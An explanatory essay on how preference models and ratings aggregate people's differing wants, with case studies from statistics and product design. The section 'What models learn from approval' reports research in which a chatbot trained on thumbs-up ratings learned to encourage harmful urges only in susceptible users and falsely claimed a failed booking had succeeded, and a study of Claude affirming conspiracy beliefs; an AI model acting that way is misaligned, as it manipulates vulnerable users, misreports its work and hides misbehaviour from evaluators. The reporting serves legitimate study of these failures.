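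The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair of answers, and a model that can give any answer any score. It holds because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its recorded one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for an average of 60%. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%. C's average is 20%. The model therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A to either of the other answers.

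| | Recorded share | Best-fitting model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen over B | 60% | 42% |
| A chosen over C | 60% | 78% |
| B chosen over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that most people prefer B to A, but most people in its training data prefer A to B. This population has a clear majority favourite, unlike Condorcet's three groups of users, whose majority preferences formed a cycle. The model fails to identify the favourite because a single set of scores can't reproduce all three preference shares.

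No rater ranks C first, but including C changes which answer the model puts first. The model would have put A first if raters had compared only A and B, or if they had compared A with B far more often than either with C. In practice, a company compares whatever answers its system happens to produce, so the winner can depend on which other answers were available.

B may still be the better answer to give everyone, because nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. Whether it is depends on how much people care, which a choice between two answers doesn't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, no method can always rank answers by their average benefit using such choices.

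They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose including this information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 10. It would raise the average benefit by 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons would go against it, so the model would learn to leave it out.

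Pooling causes this harm when differences between people are tied to particular answers, as with the grant. It does not when raters differ only through random errors that are equally likely to affect every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that in that case, under fairly mild conditions, the model ranks answers by their average benefit.

Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three answers, people who prefer A could claim to prefer C to B. If just over a third of them did so, B's average would fall below 60% and the model would put A first. A single user has almost no influence on a large dataset, so the risk comes mainly from organised groups.

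### What models learn from approval

A preference model has no information about who is choosing, but a chatbot trained on ratings of its own conversations may pick up clues about each user from the text. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would learn to use these clues. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

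In one setting, the chatbot played a therapist to simulated users who described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. Of these users, 2% were susceptible, meaning they gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged them to act on the urge. The others rewarded sound advice. After training, the chatbot encouraged the susceptible users and behaved well with the rest. In the main version, the users' descriptions hinted that the susceptible ones were gullible or overdependent on the therapist, but the result also held without those hints.

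Treating the two groups of users differently earned the most approval, because treating everyone alike would have lost points with one group. This behaviour is also hard to find in aggregate data, since 98% of users were getting good advice. The trained model scored about the same as the original on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

Two attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. Adding examples of safe behaviour, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to change what the chatbot said to susceptible users, but made it look safer on the public tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In another, the chatbot had learned to claim that it had booked a trip when the booking tool had failed. With the filter, it stopped doing this, but tried to talk users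 out of the trip instead.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which gave approval as instructed. Their experiment shows how training on approval could harm a small minority of users without anyone noticing, but not how often this happens in real products.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Using Anthropic's analysis tool, they flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy. In others, it declared a partner "toxic" or wrote personal messages that the user seemed to send word for word.

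Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds appeared in 0.01% to 0.1%. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. The overall rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who mainly asks for personal advice.

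Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations in general.

One reading is that people like being agreed with and don't notice the harm when they give the rating. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief during the conversation also gave more thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average only when a conversation showed that a user had acted, or made a judgment, against their own values. But the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, so low ratings are to be expected. Someone who regrets a message a week later may never return to change their rating.

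The other reading of the ratings is that people do want direct verdicts and ready-made messages, and that many of them are right to. Sharma and colleagues flagged the potential for harm, but in most cases they could not show that any harm had followed. A person who asks for help ending a relationship, gets a message they like and sends it may have got what they wanted. The researchers themselves suggest that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else.

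The ratings fit both readings, but it is also possible that people who confide in a chatbot give higher ratings whatever it says. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all topics, so differences in subject matter probably don't explain it. But they could not compare ratings of different answers in the same conversation, so they can't tell whether these users would have rated a more cautious answer lower.

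The share of rated conversations with a potential for distortion also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. That could happen without any change in how Claude treats people. If a better model led to fewer complaints about basic errors, other conversations would make up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues mention this explanation, along with new Claude models and users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

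They also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts meant to provoke distorting answers and had Claude answer each one 32 times. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change how common distorting answers were. The preference model therefore didn't share the apparent tilt of the raw ratings, but it didn't correct for it either. The software that judged the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

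### Whether a rating expresses a preference

All of this assumes that people have a view and that their rating expresses it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should check this before deciding how to combine ratings. In one dataset, a person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another person scored the same neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the first person had no real preference, while the second formed one on the spot, depending on whether the answer seemed balanced or evasive.

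In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Some pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words, and 17% of the time a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Random rating errors would largely cancel out in an average. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average. When they removed the inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. A company that counts every rating equally would therefore train its system to a more permissive standard than the consistent raters would choose.

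The consistent raters' standard isn't necessarily the right one. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by how much a person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. By this measure, a rater who calls everything about weapons harmful would count as more consistent than one who separates a question about military history from a request for instructions, though the second rater is judging more carefully.

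Some verdicts may also have changed because the vote was close. In a simulation with five raters per request, 17 verdicts changed when all five came from the consistent half, and 11 changed when all five came from the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better AI system. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't avoid it by recruiting different kinds of people.

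A forced choice can also hide that a person would be happy with several answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on local topics. Three people saw each prompt with three answers, and each person could accept any number of them. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three people.

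Chua and colleagues see this as a sign that Malaysians judge answers from several legitimate cultural or historical viewpoints. But participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If each person had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two accepted answers. The observed 79% therefore reflects how readily people accepted answers, and is no evidence that they divided into groups with different views.

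The study does show how much information is lost by choosing a single winner. Participants accepted about two of the three answers on average. Answers labelled B were accepted 220 times, A 212 times and C 193 times. Yet when the researchers picked one winner per prompt, A won 57 times, B 36 and C 14. Ties are common with three raters, so the rule for breaking them probably explains much of A's lead. A system trained only on the winners would learn that people rarely want C, even though participants accepted it 60% of the time.

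### One model or many

Researchers disagree about what to do when people want different things. The simplest option is to keep a single averaged model. It is cheap to train, outsiders can check one system instead of millions, and everybody can expect the same standards from it. Averaging is also the right way to handle disagreement caused by random error, but it disadvantages people whose wishes consistently differ from those of most raters.

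A company could instead estimate how much opinions about each answer vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this by giving each answer a range of possible scores rather than a single score. They tested the idea on a dataset in which half the comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, without telling the model which was which. When they then used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its safety rules, an ordinary preference model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the prompts.

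Estimating the range didn't help by itself, because a model that used the average of each range still rated the harmful answer higher 32% of the time. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range cut the figure to 13%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer stayed at 66%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68%. This rule gives the strongest objections the most weight, which makes sense for dangerous content but would be a poor way to choose between long and short answers.

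Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a poor basis for estimating how widely opinions vary. If 60% of people approve of a policy, they may mildly like it while the rest mildly dislike it, or both sides may feel strongly. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 people in Thailand to rate 1,020 statements and questions about social attitudes, then used the ratings of about half of them to predict the spread of the others' ratings. With a five-point scale, a trained model needed 44% fewer people than simple averaging to predict equally well, but with yes-or-no ratings it had almost no advantage because the answers contained too little information for it to use.

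Another option is to group people with similar tastes and train a preference model for each group. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) took 21 people who had compared summaries and divided them into two groups. The single model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. Guessing would get 50%, so all three models did badly, and the gain from grouping is too small to show whether grouping helps.

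Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that models should learn each person's preferences. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a system trained on the average will favour directness and serve the 40% badly. A personalised system could satisfy both groups without making anyone worse off. The argument is strong for matters of taste, such as length, tone and level of detail, where one person's choice hardly affects anyone else.

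The case for personalisation is weaker when ratings are an unreliable guide to what a person wants. If a model is trained on one person's ratings, other people's ratings can't cancel out the errors, so three arbitrary scores for a greeting might change its behaviour a lot. Personalisation could also entrench a passing wish. Someone who gives a thumbs up to reassurance during a bad month could keep getting it after they have come to prefer frank advice. Gârbacea accepts that a system which satisfies people's current preferences too well may give them fewer reasons to revise those preferences.

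Williams and colleagues point out that harmful personalisation can look just like a hidden flaw, because the system misbehaves only with particular users. Gârbacea replies that an averaged system also manipulates people, by pushing everyone towards the majority's tastes. This reply is unconvincing, since a system that treats everyone alike can't single out one person's weaknesses.

Gârbacea proposes *bounded personalisation*, in which the system would adapt its style to each user but never its factual accuracy or safety rules. Emotional conversations, questions of values and vulnerable users would fall in between, with extra safeguards. But style and substance overlap. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude most often risked distorting someone's beliefs by agreeing emphatically with what the person already thought. A user who likes an enthusiastic tone could therefore get more of this agreement,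 even if the system kept its facts the same for everyone.

Gârbacea also proposes that people should be able to see, correct and delete the preferences a system has learned about them, and that their explicit instructions should override its guesses. A person could then ask for frank advice, and the system would keep giving it even if they later gave a thumbs up to flattery.

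## Would a full record of each person settle what they want?

Many problems with ratings arise because companies have only a few answers from each person, or can't link the answers to a person at all. A company could collect much more by offering people every possible choice, asking them the same question again, following them for years and, in principle, recording everything they do. Each kind of data rules out some mistakes about individuals, but even a complete record of behaviour doesn't show which parts of it people would call errors.

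### Choice shares from every menu

Suppose a city is considering four transport policies: a railway, more buses, a congestion charge and bike lanes. It polls residents on every combination of two or more policies and publishes the share who would pick each policy. Two quite different cities could get identical results in all eleven polls.

| | Half the residents rank the policies | The other half rank them |
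|---|---|---|
| City 1 | railway, buses, charge, bike lanes | buses, railway, bike lanes, charge |
| City 2 | railway, buses, bike lanes, charge | buses, railway, charge, bike lanes |

In both cities, half the residents prefer the railway to buses, half prefer the charge to bike lanes, and everyone ranks the railway and buses above the charge and bike lanes. But the residents who prefer the railway to buses also prefer the charge to bike lanes in City 1, while in City 2 they prefer bike lanes to the charge. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn published this example in 1998, using letters instead of policies. *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice* (Chambers and Turansick, 2024) calls it the classic counterexample to the idea that choice shares reveal the mix of preferences behind them.

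In *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, Caradonna and Turansick (2026) work out how much this can matter when all four rankings occur in one city. In their example, 62.5% of residents prefer the railway to buses and 62.5% prefer bike lanes to the charge. Between 25% and 62.5% of residents could hold both preferences. Duncan and Davis's bounds give the same range, because even a complete set of polls determines only how common each preference is.

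Caradonna and Turansick also prove that all such failures have the same cause. If two populations produce the same shares in every poll, a series of swaps can turn one into the other. Each swap takes two rankings that have the same options at the top, but in a different order, and exchanges the order of their remaining options. With three or fewer options, the shares do determine the mix of rankings, provided that everyone has a consistent ranking.

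An analyst could get round the problem by assuming that nobody holds certain rankings. Chambers and Turansick show that, with n options, shares can identify a mix of at most (n − 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 rankings. That is 50 of the 120 possible rankings of five options, and 1,794 of the 362,880 rankings of nine. An analyst with nine options would therefore have to rule out more than 99.5% of rankings in advance, which is a strong assumption when people's tastes are what the analyst is trying to learn.

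Alternatively, the analyst could assume that everyone follows expected utility theory. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer with proving in 2006 that shares of choices between gambles are then enough. The city could offer four coin flips, each giving a form of public transport on heads and one of the other policies on tails. Someone who follows the theory would pick the flip that combines their favourite form of transport with their favourite other policy, so the shares would show which preferences go together. But many people don't follow the theory, and *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) finds that without this assumption the shares no longer reveal how choices from two menus are related. The city can solve this problem by asking each resident to choose from both menus and keeping the two answers together.

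### Asking the same question twice

Linking a person's answers to different questions shows which preferences go together, and repeating a question shows how settled a preference is. A 60/40 split can come from people with fixed tastes or from people who waver. Asking everyone a second time distinguishes these cases, as it does with the two product designs.

Most groups probably contain some of each, and the share of people who switch shows how much their tastes differ. Suppose people choose between a short answer and a long one. Let p be one person's chance of choosing the short answer and m the average chance. Since a person switches with probability 2p(1 − p),

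variance of p across people = m(1 − m) − (share who switch) / 2

If 60% choose the short answer and 40% of people switch, the variance in people's individual chances of choosing it is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, so those chances typically differ from 60% by about 20 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) warns that a person's repeated answers may be correlated. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more settled than they are. A longer gap between the questions makes this less likely but gives their tastes more time to change.

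Whether people waver or disagree also affects how researchers should test theories. Suppose people choose between a sure sum and a gamble, and then between versions of both in which every chance of winning is a quarter as large. Under expected utility theory, nobody's preference should change, so if people only disagree, the same share will pick the safer option each time. But if everyone prefers the safer option and sometimes picks the other by mistake, smaller chances make the two options more alike and mistakes more common. The share choosing the safer option might then fall from 80% to 59% even though everyone's preferences still fit the theory.

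Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, therefore propose counting only cases where the majority changes sides. Of 143 experiments, 41% pass this test in the direction that critics of the theory expect and 7% in the other. An earlier survey had classed 78% of the same experiments as consistent with the expected effect. The stricter test makes sense for one person's repeated choices, but it can mislead when members of a group have different preferences and sometimes choose against them. Suppose 55% of people choose the safer option 98% of the time and the rest never do, so that it gets 54% of choices. If slips then become more common, so that the first group chooses it 73% of the time and the others 8%, the safer option's share falls to 44%. The majority has changed sides although each person still prefers the same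 option. Researchers can detect this only by asking each person several times.

### Habits and lasting differences

People who used a product last month are more likely to use it this month. Using it may build a habit, or the same keen people may keep coming back, as in the example of falling dropout rates. A company needs to know which is true before it pays for free trials, because a trial can create lasting users only if using the product changes people.

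Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, compares the two explanations by imagining that each person has an urn of red and black balls. Each period, people draw a ball, put it back and do the thing in question if the ball is red. If people differ in lasting ways, their urns have different mixes that never change. If they form habits, all the urns start with the same mix, but every red draw adds more red balls to that person's urn.

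Suppose half of a group uses an assistant in the first week. If people have lasting differences, half of them might have a 90% chance of using it in any given week and the others a 10% chance. If use depends on habit instead, everyone might start with a 50% chance, which becomes 82% after a week of using it and 18% after a week without.

| First two weeks | Share of people, either way | Use it in week 3 if people differ | Use it in week 3 if people form habits |
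|---|---|---|---|
| Used it in both | 41% | 89% | 82% |
| Used it, then didn't | 9% | 50% | 18% |
| Didn't use it, then did | 9% | 50% | 82% |
| Used it in neither | 41% | 11% | 18% |

Even with a separate record for each person, it takes a third week of data to distinguish the explanations, because the order of the first two weeks helps predict the third only if something about people changes. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) describes a test of this kind, but cautions that a failed test doesn't show whether the cause is habit, changing tastes or temporary influences that carry over from week to week.

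Suppose people used the assistant exactly when they had a project that needed it. If a project had an 82% chance of continuing into the next week, and people without one had an 18% chance of getting one, the results would match the habit column however long the company kept records. To find out whether using the assistant makes people more likely to use it later, the company could give randomly chosen people a reason to use it for one week and see whether they use it more than the others afterwards.

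Heckman applied his approach to the employment of 198 married white women aged 45 to 59 in 1968. About 80% worked in all three of the years he studied or in none of them. His estimate of the effect of recent work on current work fell from 1.46 to 0.136 on his model's scale once he allowed for unmeasured differences between the women. The smaller estimate was borderline significant, and he found no clear effect among women aged 30 to 44.

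His results also show why following people over time isn't a complete solution. The unmeasured influences changed, with a correlation of about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 over two years. He also had to estimate how much each woman had worked before the record began. An AI company's logs have the same gap, because new users may bring habits from other products. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that a long enough record allows consistent estimates, but only if the model describes the changes correctly. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) still calls separating habit from unobserved differences the central difficulty.

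The same question arises when people seem to get better at using AI. In February 2026, Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, or 3 to 4 points more often after controlling for the task and other factors. The longer-term users may have learned from experience, but Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may have been different from the start, and that people who got poor results may have left.

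Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 individual users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Those who became heavy users behaved differently from the others even in their early conversations. Over time, individuals' messages became 6% to 10% more complex, and the share of tasks completed rose by at most 2%. Changes in the whole user base were about three times as large, mostly because new users differed from earlier ones.

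This makes learning a less likely explanation for much of Anthropic's gap, though the products and periods differ. The evidence on completed tasks is also weak, because the software that judged them often disagreed with human judges. Stable behaviour may also come from habit. Hicke and Tomlinson cite a study in which other chatbot users settled into ways of phrasing requests within three to five conversations. In a six-month record, a habit formed that quickly would look almost the same as a lasting difference.

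### Estimating one person from a few answers

Most people leave far fewer answers than these methods need. A company could use each person's own average, which chance can easily distort, or give everyone the group's average, which ignores their differences. *Partial pooling* combines them:

estimate = w × (person's average) + (1 − w) × (population average)

w = B / (B + W / n)

B is the variance between people's true averages, W is the variance of one person's ratings around their own average, and n is the number of ratings that person has given. The weight on a person's own record rises when people differ more from each other, when each person's ratings vary less, or when the person has given more ratings.

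Suppose users rate answers from −1 to 1, the population averages 0.6, the variance between users (B) is 0.04 and the variance within each user's ratings (W) is 0.24. If a user has left six ratings averaging 0.9, that average gets a weight of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.24/6), or one half, and the estimate for the user is 0.75.

| Ratings left | Weight on the user's own average | Estimate for a user averaging 0.9 |
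|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.64 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 24 | 80% | 0.84 |
| 100 | 94% | 0.88 |

These estimates are closer to the truth on average than either alternative, but they make people look too alike. With six ratings per person, the estimates would have a variance of 0.02, half that of the true averages. A company that used them to count its unhappiest users would find too few.

The formula also uses only how much people differ, not how those differences are distributed. If half the users truly averaged 0.4 and half 0.8, the mean would still be 0.6 and the variance 0.04, so the user's estimate would still be 0.75, even though nobody in that population has that average. A model that allowed for two groups would put this user close to 0.8.

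Preference models can also allow for differences between raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a common method that gives each rater a reliability number, β, which multiplies the difference between two answers' scores. People with a high β nearly always choose the higher-scoring answer, and people with a β of zero choose at random. But someone with unusual tastes will also get a low β. If they consistently choose what others reject, the best-fitting β is negative, and the model treats them as sharing everyone else's goals but reliably failing to achieve them, when they may want something else.

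### Wants and mistakes

More ratings would not resolve this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as the product of a goal and a way of turning goals into actions, which they call a *planner*. They show that even if an observer knew what the person would do in every situation, any goal could be paired with some planner that would produce exactly that behaviour.

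Suppose Ann always chooses the shortest answer available. She might want short answers and choose perfectly, or she might want long answers and choose as badly as possible. Let R be a score that is higher for shorter answers. The answer with the highest R also has the lowest −R, so a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R always make the same choice. The two accounts therefore predict the same behaviour in every experiment, but they imply opposite advice about what to give Ann.

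Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler theory, as scientists usually do when theories fit equally well, doesn't settle what Ann wants, because reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Two other accounts are also about as simple as any can be. In one, Ann has no goals and just behaves as she does. In the other, she wants to do exactly what she does.

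A realistic account would have to describe a person's particular errors and how strong they are, which takes much more detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue plausibly, but don't prove, that realistic accounts are more complex.

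Nobody seriously thinks Ann is trying to fail, but the idea that people want whatever they do is more dangerous because it sounds reasonable. A media platform relies on this idea when it treats engagement as a sign of satisfaction, and it could predict its users' behaviour perfectly while still being wrong about what they want.

Observers therefore need assumptions that go beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and several kinds are available.

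Researchers can assume which errors people make. In many methods, they assume that people usually choose the better option and make mistakes at random. In others, they include a specific bias, such as present bias, and estimate its strength together with the person's preferences. This works if those assumptions are right, but researchers will mistake any systematic error they leave out for a preference.

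Researchers can also ask people which choices they regret. The answers add information that a list of choices lacks, but people's judgments of their own choices aren't stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change what people say they value. And people sometimes regret good decisions, such as a sensible bet that lost.

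Researchers can also give more weight to choices made under better conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing confidently. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. Watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards would help to show which she wants. Similarly, Enke and colleagues found that people discounted the future much more consistently in decisions where they were certain of their answer and gave the same one when asked again. But someone still has to decide which conditions are better. A person may plan at noon to stay at home that night, then go out at midnight, and it isn't obvious which choice is the mistake.

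Judgements about other people's mistakes are still not arbitrary. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree on when somebody else is being irrational, and infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. Different kinds of evidence can also support one another. If a user regrets late-night sessions, sets a limit when planning ahead and then breaks it as present bias predicts, there is a strong case that the sessions are a mistake. But if the user regrets them every morning and declines a limit whenever the app offers one, a longer log of sessions won't show whether the regret or the refusals reflect what the user wants.

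## When have group-level figures misled policy or product design?

Governments and companies often have to act without knowing what each person wants or needs, and group-level figures may be the best evidence they have. These figures can mislead them in two ways. In an error of *aggregation*, the figure describes the group correctly, but decision-makers draw the wrong conclusion about its members. Individual records would reveal this mistake. A *poor measure* records the wrong thing even for one person, so individual records wouldn't correct it. For example, if a company treats time spent in an app as a sign of satisfaction, knowing how long each user spent won't show which users are satisfied.

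### Dietary fat and breast cancer

In countries where people eat more fat, more women get breast cancer. *A meta-analysis of studies of dietary fat and breast cancer risk* puts the correlation between countries at 0.8 to 0.9. It cites a 1988 analysis by the statistician Ross Prentice and colleagues, which found that neither total calories nor any other part of the diet could explain the pattern. Such comparisons, along with experiments on rodents, led many researchers to think that a woman could lower her own risk by eating less fat.

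But as with Robinson's states, countries differ in many ways at once. *The role of diet in the development of breast cancer* points out that fat intake is generally a sign of affluence. Women in low-risk countries also tend to start menstruating later, reach menopause earlier and weigh less after it, all of which lower the risk of breast cancer. Supporters of the fat hypothesis reply that nutrition influences all three, so diet may affect the disease partly through them. National figures can't show which side is right.

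Studies of individuals found a much weaker relation than the country figures had suggested. *Dietary fat and breast cancer risk revisited* (Boyd, Stone and colleagues, 2003) combined 45 estimates and found that people who ate the most fat had a 13% higher risk than those who ate the least. The true difference could be larger, because people report their diets inaccurately, or smaller, because people who eat little fat may have other habits that protect them.

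The Women's Health Initiative, a large US research programme, tested in a randomised trial whether a low-fat diet reduces the risk of breast cancer. It assigned 19,541 women aged 50 to 79 to a low-fat diet and 29,294 to their usual one (Prentice, Caan and colleagues, 2006, *Low-Fat Dietary Pattern and Risk of Invasive Breast Cancer*). The women in the diet group attended 18 group sessions in the first year, then sessions every three months. Their goal was to get 20% of their energy from fat and to eat more vegetables, fruit and grains.

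The trial's designers assumed that women who got 20% of their energy from fat throughout their lives would have half as much breast cancer as women who got 40%, or 2.5% less for each percentage point of fat. They expected the two groups' fat intake to differ by 11 to 13 points and the benefit to build up steadily over ten years. A 12-point difference would then lower the breast cancer rate by 30% after ten years, and by a little under half of that on average over a nine-year trial, which is close to the 14% reduction they projected.

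After an average of 8.1 years, the rate of breast cancer was 9% lower in the diet group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 17% lower to 1% higher, so the result fell just short of statistical significance.

Prentice and colleagues defended the hypothesis by pointing out that the difference between the two groups' diets was only about 70% of what had been planned. In the sixth year, only 14% of the diet group met the target for fat. Under the designers' assumptions, this smaller difference and the shorter follow-up would produce a reduction of 8% to 9%, which is almost exactly what happened. Among women who had eaten the most fat before the trial, the rate was 22% lower in the diet group. However, the researchers made more than twenty such comparisons, and a few would look promising by chance alone. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Low-fat diet probably does help prevent breast cancer*,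 Prentice complained that the popular press in particular had reported the results far too dismissively.

He was right that the trial didn't refute the hypothesis, but it didn't confirm it either, because the diet may have had no effect on how many women got breast cancer. The women in the diet group also ate more vegetables and fruit, and in the first year they lost about 2 kg more than the others, so even a clear benefit would not have shown that eating less fat was the cause.

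In a longer follow-up, Pichardo, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-fat dietary pattern and dietary advanced glycation end-products intake* that the rate of death from breast cancer over 20 years was 21% lower in the diet group (confidence interval 3% to 36% lower). But the trial's main outcome was how many women got the disease, and Ligibel (2019), in *Is It Time to Give Breast Cancer Patients a Prescription*, says the diet did not lower that risk.

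The main mistake was drawing conclusions about individuals from country-level figures. The correlation may well have been accurate for countries, but it couldn't show how much one woman's risk would change if she changed her diet, and its strength made the evidence seem far more conclusive than it was. The researchers did at least test the inference, but they needed a trial of nearly 49,000 women to find out how little the country figures had established.

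### Spending on poor areas

UK governments have long given extra money to deprived areas, partly because they see this as an effective way to reach poor people. They choose the areas using an index that combines measures such as income, employment and health into one score for each area.

A high score doesn't mean that most of an area's residents are poor, and most poor people may live in areas with lower scores. Suppose a country has 100 areas with 1,000 people each. The share of people who are poor is 40% in the 20 poorest areas, 20% in the next 20, and 5% in the other 60.

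| Areas that get the money | Poor people reached | Share of all poor people reached | Share of residents there who are poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 20 | 8,000 | 53% | 40% |
| Poorest 40 | 12,000 | 80% | 30% |
| All 100 | 15,000 | 100% | 15% |

If the government spends only in the poorest 20 areas, nearly half of the country's poor people get nothing, and six in ten of the residents who benefit aren't poor. If it also spends in the next 20 areas, it reaches many more poor people, but an even larger share of the residents who benefit aren't poor.

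In *Is targeting deprived areas an effective means to reach poor people?*, Tunstall and Lupton (2003) used the 2000 Index of Multiple Deprivation and found that area targeting reached poor people, especially poor children, more completely than its opponents had claimed. But it was also relatively inefficient, because much of the help went to people who weren't poor.

Their findings are also the best defence of the policy. Identifying every poor person costs money too, and how much the inefficiency matters depends on what the government provides. If it pays a grant to every resident of a poor area, much of the money goes to people who don't need it. If it repairs the local school, better-off families also benefit, but this adds little to the cost of helping the poor ones.

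Treating everyone in a deprived area as poor, or assuming that hardly anybody elsewhere is, would be an aggregation error. Tunstall and Lupton don't show that ministers believed either, so the case is better evidence of a drawback than of a mistake. Their figures are also more than twenty years old, and the balance may have shifted as people moved and incomes changed.

### The Windows 8 Start menu

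In October 2011 Microsoft explained why its next operating system, Windows 8, would replace the Start menu, a list of programs that opened from the corner of the screen, with a full-screen page of tiles. *The Building Windows 8 Blog* (Sinofsky, 2022) collects the posts in which Sinofsky's team argued for the change.

Microsoft relied on usage data from computers whose owners had agreed to share it. People using Windows 7 opened the Start menu 11% less often than people using the older Windows Vista. On Windows 7, 85% of people had at least three programs pinned to the taskbar, the strip along the bottom of the screen, but only 23% had that many pinned to the Start menu. Microsoft concluded that most people now started their programs from the taskbar, that the menu was a poor everyday launcher, and that it was therefore free to redesign the menu.

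How often people use something is a poor guide to how much they need it. People open a fuse box far less often than a fridge, but they need both. Microsoft acknowledged that people depended on the Start menu to search their computers and to see all their programs. In one of its studies, users launched an average of 57 different programs over several months, but a taskbar on a small screen had room for 22.

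The pinning figures were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Windows 7 came with three programs already pinned to the taskbar, so people who had never pinned anything could count towards the 85%. Microsoft acknowledged that the taskbar and the menu had different defaults, but replied that many people customised both.

The 11% fall in Start menu openings doesn't show how many people used the menu less, but iTnews' *Microsoft Start menu use falls with Windows 7* reported it as an 11% fall in the number of users who opened the menu at all.

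The averages also combined very different users. Among home users, 81% still had the standard set of links on the right-hand side of the menu, compared with under 2% of business customers, because their administrators had usually changed the menu. When a reader objected that many businesses switch the reporting off, Microsoft replied that it still received a huge amount of data from them and often called its data a "census". But a census includes people who would rather not take part, and collecting more records from volunteers does not provide information about those who declined.

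Another reader wrote that he regularly used 50 programs and folders in a working session. Microsoft replied with a table showing that 91% of sessions never had more than 14 windows open. Like many AI usage figures, that percentage counts sessions rather than people, so it doesn't show how many people sometimes had more than 14 open.

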